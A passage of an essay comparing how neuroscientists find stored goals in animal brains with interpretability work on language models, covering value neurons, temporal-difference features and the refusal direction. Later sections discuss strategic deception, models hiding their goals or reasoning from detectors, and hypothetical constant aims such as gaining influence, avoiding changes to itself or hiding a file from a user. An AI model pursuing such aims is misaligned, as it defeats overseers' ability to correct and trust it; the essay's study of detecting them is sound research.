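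The philosopher Frances Egan instead treats talk of representation as a useful gloss on a mechanism. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), she separates this gloss from the theory proper, which describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes and how it does so. One of her examples is a model of reaching in which the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If a cup is 30 centimetres to the right and 40 ahead, and the hand is 10 to the right and 15 ahead, the result is 20 to the right and 25 ahead. The theory describes this subtraction, and the gloss adds that the numbers stand for the positions of a hand and a cup, which shows how the subtraction helps someone pick up the cup.

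For the fly, the theory would be that the turning signal is proportional to sin(G − H), where G and H are the positions of two bumps of activity. Calling G the "goal direction" would be the gloss. Egan's approach lets researchers keep this convenient language without first explaining what makes brain activity about a direction. But on her view, the choice of gloss depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain, so there might be no single correct answer to whether a pattern in a rat's brain specifies "the left well", "the water in the left well" or "the nearest drink". Someone trying to read the rat's goal would want to know which it was, because the answer affects where the rat will go if the water moves.

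Other researchers rely mainly on intervention. Ballesta and colleagues passed currents through monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex to find out whether value signals affect choice, and Mussells Pires and colleagues used a laser to set a fly's direction. Intervention produces the evidence that matters most for changing a goal, and Bennett and Hacker could accept all of it, because they don't object to causal claims. But intervention alone cannot distinguish a state that specifies the well on the left from one that only commands a left turn, so the four-part test also has explicit criteria for what the activity specifies.

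In *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019), the neuroscientist Romain Brette argues that it is misleading to say, as neuroscientists often do, that neurons encode things. An experimenter can read a neuron's firing rate as a code for some quantity only by knowing the conditions of the experiment, which can't be learned from the firing rate alone. The monkey's neuron that fired for lemon Kool-Aid in one block and for grape juice in the next illustrates the problem. Brette also points out that a spike is an event that affects other neurons at a particular moment, whereas a firing rate is a number an experimenter calculates by counting spikes over a period. He prefers to describe how neurons, body and surroundings continually affect one another.

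Describing the brain without mentioning codes or representations avoids assuming that the brain can read whatever an experimenter can decode. But it also gives up a compact way of stating what a signal is for, which has helped researchers design experiments. And it might not eliminate stored goals, because such a description of the fly's circuit would still need a variable that stays fixed while the fly turns and determines the direction in which it settles.

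## What the findings in brains suggest about artificial networks

Researchers could apply the four-part test to any system whose internal states they can record and change, which is much easier to do in artificial neural networks than in brains. Some researchers have already looked in these networks for the signals that neuroscientists found in animals. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports that language models contain "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons".

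A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, through a stack of layers, and each layer modifies the list. The list usually has thousands of entries, and Xu and colleagues call each position in it a neuron.

### Picking out the neurons

Xu and colleagues define the value of a partly written answer as the chance that the model will end up with the correct answer if it carries on from there:

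V(s) = P(correct answer | s).

Researchers trained a probe, a small separate network, to read expected future reward from a model's hidden state. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They adjusted the probe so that each prediction matched the next one and the last matched the actual result, as in temporal-difference learning. Then they kept only the 1 per cent of the model's neurons that the probe weighted most heavily. The probe predicted success about as well from these neurons as from the whole hidden state.

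The probe's accuracy is the chance that it gives a higher score to a question the model answers correctly than to one it gets wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. At the end of an answer, accuracy was mostly above 0.8 in four models. Before the model had written anything, it was much lower. A probe trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another reached 0.692, but the length of the question alone gave 0.661. Much of this early signal may therefore reflect how difficult the question is.

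To look for a counterpart to dopamine neurons, the researchers had a model continue many times from the end of each paragraph of an answer, and counted how often it got the answer right. If 3 of 10 continuations succeed before a certain paragraph and 8 of 10 succeed after it, the paragraph has raised the chance of success by about 0.5, and this change is the prediction error. A second probe learned to predict these errors from the hidden state, using only paragraphs where the error was larger than 0.3 in either direction. In one model, its predictions had a modest average rank correlation of 0.28 with the actual errors across all layers. When the researchers used such a probe to choose between possible next steps, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 90.7 to 94.4 per cent.

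The first version of the paper used a less convincing method to identify dopamine neurons. It scored each neuron by its typical highest activation during unexpected successes, minus its typical lowest activation during unexpected failures. But a neuron whose activation swung widely during every answer would also have scored well. The evidence was mostly plots of individual answers, in which neuron 1517 of layer 5 peaked when the model made a breakthrough and dipped when it made a mistake. The latest version uses the second probe instead, adds more comparisons, and says only that the value neurons "might be" necessary for reasoning. It also says that the comparison with neuroscience is an analogy and does not establish a biological correspondence.

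### Removing the value neurons

To find out whether a model uses its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, normally solved 75.2 per cent of a set of hard maths problems. These are its scores after they removed different groups of neurons, with the last row taken from the first version of the paper:

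| Neurons removed | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Neurons that a probe used to predict the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Neurons from a value probe trained only on the final result | 74.8% | 69.0% | 53.6% | 68.2% |

The model clearly depends on the value neurons, but the last row casts doubt on whether it depends on them because they carry value. Both value probes learned to predict whether the answer would be right, yet removing the neurons that the second probe relied on did far less harm. Xu and colleagues infer that temporal-difference training finds neurons that are more critical to reasoning. If so, those neurons must be critical for some reason other than their usefulness for predicting success.

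These neurons may simply have large activations. Setting a neuron to zero is a much bigger disturbance if its activation is usually 50 than if it is usually 0.5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possible confound, and they also note that a probe trained on different answers might pick different neurons. They tried removing several other groups known for unusually large activations or weights. Most removals made little difference, although one in layer 2 lowered the model's performance by 9.4 percentage points.

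Removing the value neurons from layer 2 cut accuracy on two sets of maths problems by about 40 points, but hardly changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall. This is consistent with these neurons tracking progress through a problem, but the difference could also arise because errors build up over a long answer. If the damage gave the model a 0.7 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it would get through a hundred steps only about half the time, while a one-step factual answer would almost always be unaffected. A fairer comparison would use long answers that require little reasoning, such as copying out a list.

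Two other papers give reasons for caution about experiments like these. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) re-examined four parallels between brains and language models, using 17 models. The claim that models contain a map of the world held up in all 17, in the sense that a probe could recover cities' latitude and longitude from the hidden state. The claim that removing different neurons impairs different languages did not hold up, because the result depended on how the researchers chose the neurons and on the text sample. The paper attributes the difference to selection and intervention, which can introduce errors that decoding alone avoids. Xu and colleagues' removal experiments involve both selection and intervention.

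*Refit the Probe* (2026) shows that deleting the one direction a probe reads does not remove the information, because a new probe can find it elsewhere in the activity. The paper recommends training a new probe on the altered activity before drawing any conclusion. If a new probe could still predict success after the value neurons were removed, the loss of value information could not easily explain why the model's performance at maths collapsed.

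### The model's goal or its chance of success

Even if these results all hold up, the value neurons track the model's chance of answering correctly rather than its goal. A model with a 70 per cent chance of solving an equation and a 70 per cent chance of proving a theorem should have the same value signal for both, so the signal fails the first part of the test. It does persist from the question to the end of the answer, as the second part requires, but it rises and falls while the goal stays the same. The removal experiments are some evidence that the model uses these neurons. However, removing them made the model worse at maths and did not make it pursue anything else, and the last part of the test requires skills to stay intact.

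It is unclear whether the signal tracks the model's success at its current task. Researchers chose to count a correct answer as reward, and they could test this choice by asking a model to give wrong answers on purpose. As the model complied, the signal should fall if it tracks correctness and rise if it tracks success at the current task. The signal would not identify the task in either case.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer parallel to the dopamine experiments, because the model received rewards during the tasks. Llama 3 70B solved three tasks by trial and error, with its past choices and their results listed in the prompt. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features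 closely matched temporal-difference errors, and changing them gave evidence that the model uses them to estimate the value of its actions.

This result is striking because nobody had trained Llama to compute prediction errors, only to predict text. But there is an important difference from dopamine, which is thought to help change the connections between neurons. Llama's connections stay fixed while it processes a prompt, so anything it learns from the prompt has to be held in its activity. Also, a prediction error is not itself a goal, either in a rat or in a language model.

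A much smaller network shows how hard it can be to separate value from the choice of action. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a network that plays the video game Pong expertly with only three active neurons in its main layer. The activity of one of them, neuron 54, gives almost no information by itself about whether to move up, move down or stay still, but it has a correlation of 0.52 with expected future reward. Removing this neuron cut the network's average winning margin from 19.4 points to 7.4.

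The paper calls neuron 54 a value encoder, but neuron 42, which does help distinguish the moves, has almost the same correlation with expected reward, 0.51. Removing neuron 54 can only have hurt the network's play by changing its moves, because the network's estimate of value doesn't directly affect the game. A neuron that is uninformative alone can still matter in combination with others, like the imaginary cell that fires whenever a rat's chosen well is behind it. None of the three neurons has to specify winning at Pong, because the network never does anything else.

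*Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) studies a direction in a language model's activity that separates good outcomes from bad ones. After reinforcement learning in a maze, this direction predicted the remaining reward much better, and shifting activity along it had a stronger effect on the model's actions. But activity along it for the same outcome still varied with what had happened earlier. A researcher using it to gauge how well things were going would have to correct for that history, just as one would have to correct for changes in the range of juice on offer when reading the monkeys' value neurons.

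According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), researchers don't yet know whether such a signal works as a common scale of value. The paper proposes a test much like the experiments that replaced water with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres. Researchers would leave out the reward and push the model's activity along the proposed direction by an amount matched to the missing reward. If the direction registers reward, the model should learn during the conversation to seek whatever came before a positive push. Swapping the pushes should then reverse its preference. A positive result would show that the model uses the signal to learn what to pursue, but it would not identify the state that specifies what the model is pursuing.

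### Four ways an intention could relate to the internals

Many people who search for goals in language models worry about strategic deception, in which a system plans to mislead its makers. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, by Eleni Angelou and Lewis Smith, argues that researchers do not know how such a plan would relate to the mechanisms they study. Deception is an intentional state, which we describe in terms of beliefs and desires. A network's internals are numbers and operations on them. Angelou and Smith describe several ways intentional states could relate to these internals.

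The most convenient case would be a simple correspondence, in which one internal variable matches the intentional state. One example is a direction in some models' activity that reliably makes them refuse a request. In animals, the nearest equivalent is the activity in the fly's brain that sets its direction of travel.

An intentional state could also consist of several simpler ones, each with its own internal variable. For example, to deceive strategically, a system would need a model of its surroundings, including what other agents believe, and some understanding of its own situation. It would also need to predict how its user will react and pursue an aim over a long period, and it might need to hide its reasoning. Angelou and Smith suggest studying these abilities separately because they probably already exist in harmless forms, so researchers wouldn't have to wait for a real case of scheming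 before collecting examples.

A network could have several overlapping mechanisms for the same state, and use different ones depending on how someone phrases a question. A detector that monitored only one would work in some conversations and fail in others. Rats may have a similar redundancy, since silencing their orbitofrontal cortex left familiar choices intact.

Finally, there may be no internal variable that matches the state. Angelou and Smith compare this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid, although no rule mentions them. They also give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and replies. The program knows that one move is better than another, but no single fact about its algorithm amounts to that knowledge. They say that if deception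 were like this, looking for its internal counterpart might be a category mistake.

These examples do not fully support that conclusion. You can follow a glider across the grid and destroy it by changing a few cells. It is a distinct state, even though it is not written into the rules. A chess program generally ends its search with a record of the best move it found, which a researcher could read or change. While running, a network could form a goal that is not written into its rules, as in Cummins's version of the queen program. It remains possible that a network has a goal that never becomes a distinct state, like that of the robot with only a list of turns.

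### The argument over the refusal direction

A commenter on the post objected that "category mistake" was too strong, because researchers have already found useful internal counterparts for some intentional states, such as refusal. The commenter argued that even if a state depended on a large part of the network, it would help to know which part. Researchers can make progress on particular states without a general theory of how intentions relate to mechanisms.

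Smith replied that they did not disagree much. He accepted that some states may have simple matches, but objected to plans that assume every important state will have one. He thought it would be a category mistake to assign a state to a part of the network if it emerges from the whole. Angelou added that even if every state relevant to safety had a simple match, researchers might not find them all before someone built a system that could carry out a deceptive plan.

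The refusal direction counts against a blanket claim that searching for goals inside networks is confused. But it offers only limited precedent for finding goals, because refusing is a behaviour rather than a goal. In Ward's terms, the direction could be a trigger, like a brain state that only produces a left turn. A model with the goal of preventing harm would refuse some requests, answer others and perhaps warn the user, depending on which would do so. To show that an internal state specified that goal, researchers would have to change the state and see all of these behaviours change together in a sensible way.

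Smith also conceded in the discussion that a probe trained on examples of an undesirable behaviour might work even if nobody understands how intentions relate to mechanisms. But someone has to label those examples correctly.

### Testing a detector without known cases

Smith took up that difficulty later in 2025 with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They argue that measuring how well a deception detector works requires examples known to be deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack suitable ones. Hayden and Niv's objection to value neurons has the same structure, because a monkey's choices are the only evidence of what its options are worth to it.

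Suppose a detector agrees with researchers' labels on 80 per cent of a set of conversations, and the labels are right 80 per cent of the time. The detector could be perfect, with every disagreement caused by a wrong label. Or it could repeat all of the researchers' mistakes, make an equal number of its own, and be right only 60 per cent of the time. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so collecting more conversations with labels of the same quality would not show which is true.

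Wrong labels are likely because deception involves more than saying something false. A model that says something false may be mistaken, or it may be telling users what they want to hear because its training rewarded that. Angelou and Smith point out that a model trained always to say that the sky is green is not deceiving anyone. A strategic deceiver would act differently if, for example, it expected someone to check. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, which makes the labels more reliable, but following an instruction to lie may involve different internal activity from deciding to deceive the person who gave the instructions.

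The problem is deeper for value than for deception. If value is only a summary of choices, no evidence could show that a monkey's choices and its values differ. Deception is defined less by behavior, because a system deceives someone only if it represents the truth and aims to make that person believe something else. Both conditions could in principle leave evidence apart from the deceptive statement itself. For example, researchers could check whether a model relies on the true answer in some other task.

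Neuroscientists have made progress without an independent measure of value, mainly by testing predictions about new situations. The exchange rate between two juices predicts choices the monkey has not yet made, and the value account predicted which way an electric current would bias the monkey's choices. Researchers could test a deception detector in a similar way. If the detector's reading rises during a conversation, the model should answer differently when the user can verify the answer, and researchers can check this by rerunning the conversation with only that detail changed. The test would be weaker evidence if the model could hide its plans well enough to give the same answer both times.

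*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the broader objection that neither observing a system's behaviour nor probing its internal states can objectively measure how goal-directed it is. This objection has some merit, because an observer always has some freedom in how to describe a goal, even after experiments have ruled out some descriptions.

However, a search for stored goals does not need an overall measure of goal-directedness. Observers could disagree about whether a fly has goals and still agree on how far its heading changed when researchers moved the activity in its brain, or on whether a change to a language model's hidden state made it book a flight to Rome instead of Paris. The objection is stronger when nobody knows which alternative goals to test, as is usual in a search for hidden goals.

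### How far the fly is a precedent

The fly's circuit is the best evidence from biology that a search for a stored goal can succeed. It shows that a network can contain a compact state that sets what the system pursues, even if nobody designed the network.

Artificial networks are also far easier to study. A researcher can save every number in a language model as it runs, not just the activity of a small sample of neurons. She can also restart the model from the same state and change one thing. She could therefore run the experiment that nobody has managed with Basu's rats. She could record a model's activity while it works towards one goal, copy part of that activity into a run with a different goal, and see which goal the model pursues. If it took sensible new steps towards the copied goal, with its knowledge and skills unchanged, that part of the activity would meet the hardest requirement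 of the four-part test.

Being able to inspect a whole network does not guarantee finding its goals, though. Anyone could read every line of Dennett's chess program without finding its goal of getting the queen out early. Searching thousands of neurons also makes it easier to find one whose activity happens to match almost any quantity. A network's chance of success often changes gradually over a long answer, so a neuron whose activity drifts for unrelated reasons can appear to track it. The same problem arose with neurons in the striatum.

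There are reasons to doubt that the fly's arrangement is typical. Evolution shaped the circuit for one task that flies constantly face. The goal it holds is a single angle, whereas a goal such as "fix this program without breaking anything that depends on it" cannot be represented as a position on a circle, and perhaps not on any simple scale. Researchers also knew where to look in the fly because they had a map of its wiring, which is much the same in every fly.

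Training does not necessarily put a signal in the same neurons each time. Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons in a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, and only about 44 per cent of the top 1 per cent were the same. That is far more than the 1 per cent expected by chance, which shows that much of the signal existed before the model was rewarded for correct answers. But the two models share most of their training, so networks trained separately could differ much more, and researchers who found a goal in one might have to search from scratch in the next.

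Language models, unlike animals, can also keep goals in written text. If someone asks a model to find a hotel for under £100, the request stays in the text that the model processes at every step, and the model may add its own plan to that text as it works. People can read the request without decoding anything, and changing it usually changes what the model pursues. This makes ordinary goals easier to find, but it helps little with a goal that conflicts with the instructions, because a deceptive system would have reason not to write that goal down.

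### Goals that never need to change

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about whether AI systems might scheme against their makers, doubts that a trained network must store its goals in a separate part. If it did, training or a researcher could replace the goals and leave the rest of the system unchanged. But the goals could be spread through the network's habits and skills, as in the robot that has only a list of turns.

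In these cases, the systems with the best candidates for stored goals are the ones that have to switch between goals, which is a clue about when to expect a slot. The fly has to keep to different directions at different times using the same legs and compass, and a separate state that sets the direction is an efficient way to do this. Basu's rats had to run to different wells on the same track. The female cricket, by contrast, always walks towards the same kind of song, and she seems to manage without any state that specifies it. The Pong network also has a single goal, which is to win at Pong.

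If this pattern holds for language models, the easiest goals to find will be those that vary from one request to the next. A model that can look for a hotel in one conversation and correct an essay in another must have something inside it that differs between the two. But a model would never need to switch away from a goal it pursued in every conversation, such as gaining influence or avoiding changes to itself, so training would be less likely to produce a separate state for that goal. Comparing the model's activity across conversations would also fail to reveal the goal, because it would be present in all of them.

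Researchers might still be able to find a constant aim. To serve it, a model would have to work out what to do in each new situation, and might form temporary goals, such as hiding a particular file from a particular user. Those goals would vary, so researchers could look for them with the same methods they use for other changing goals.
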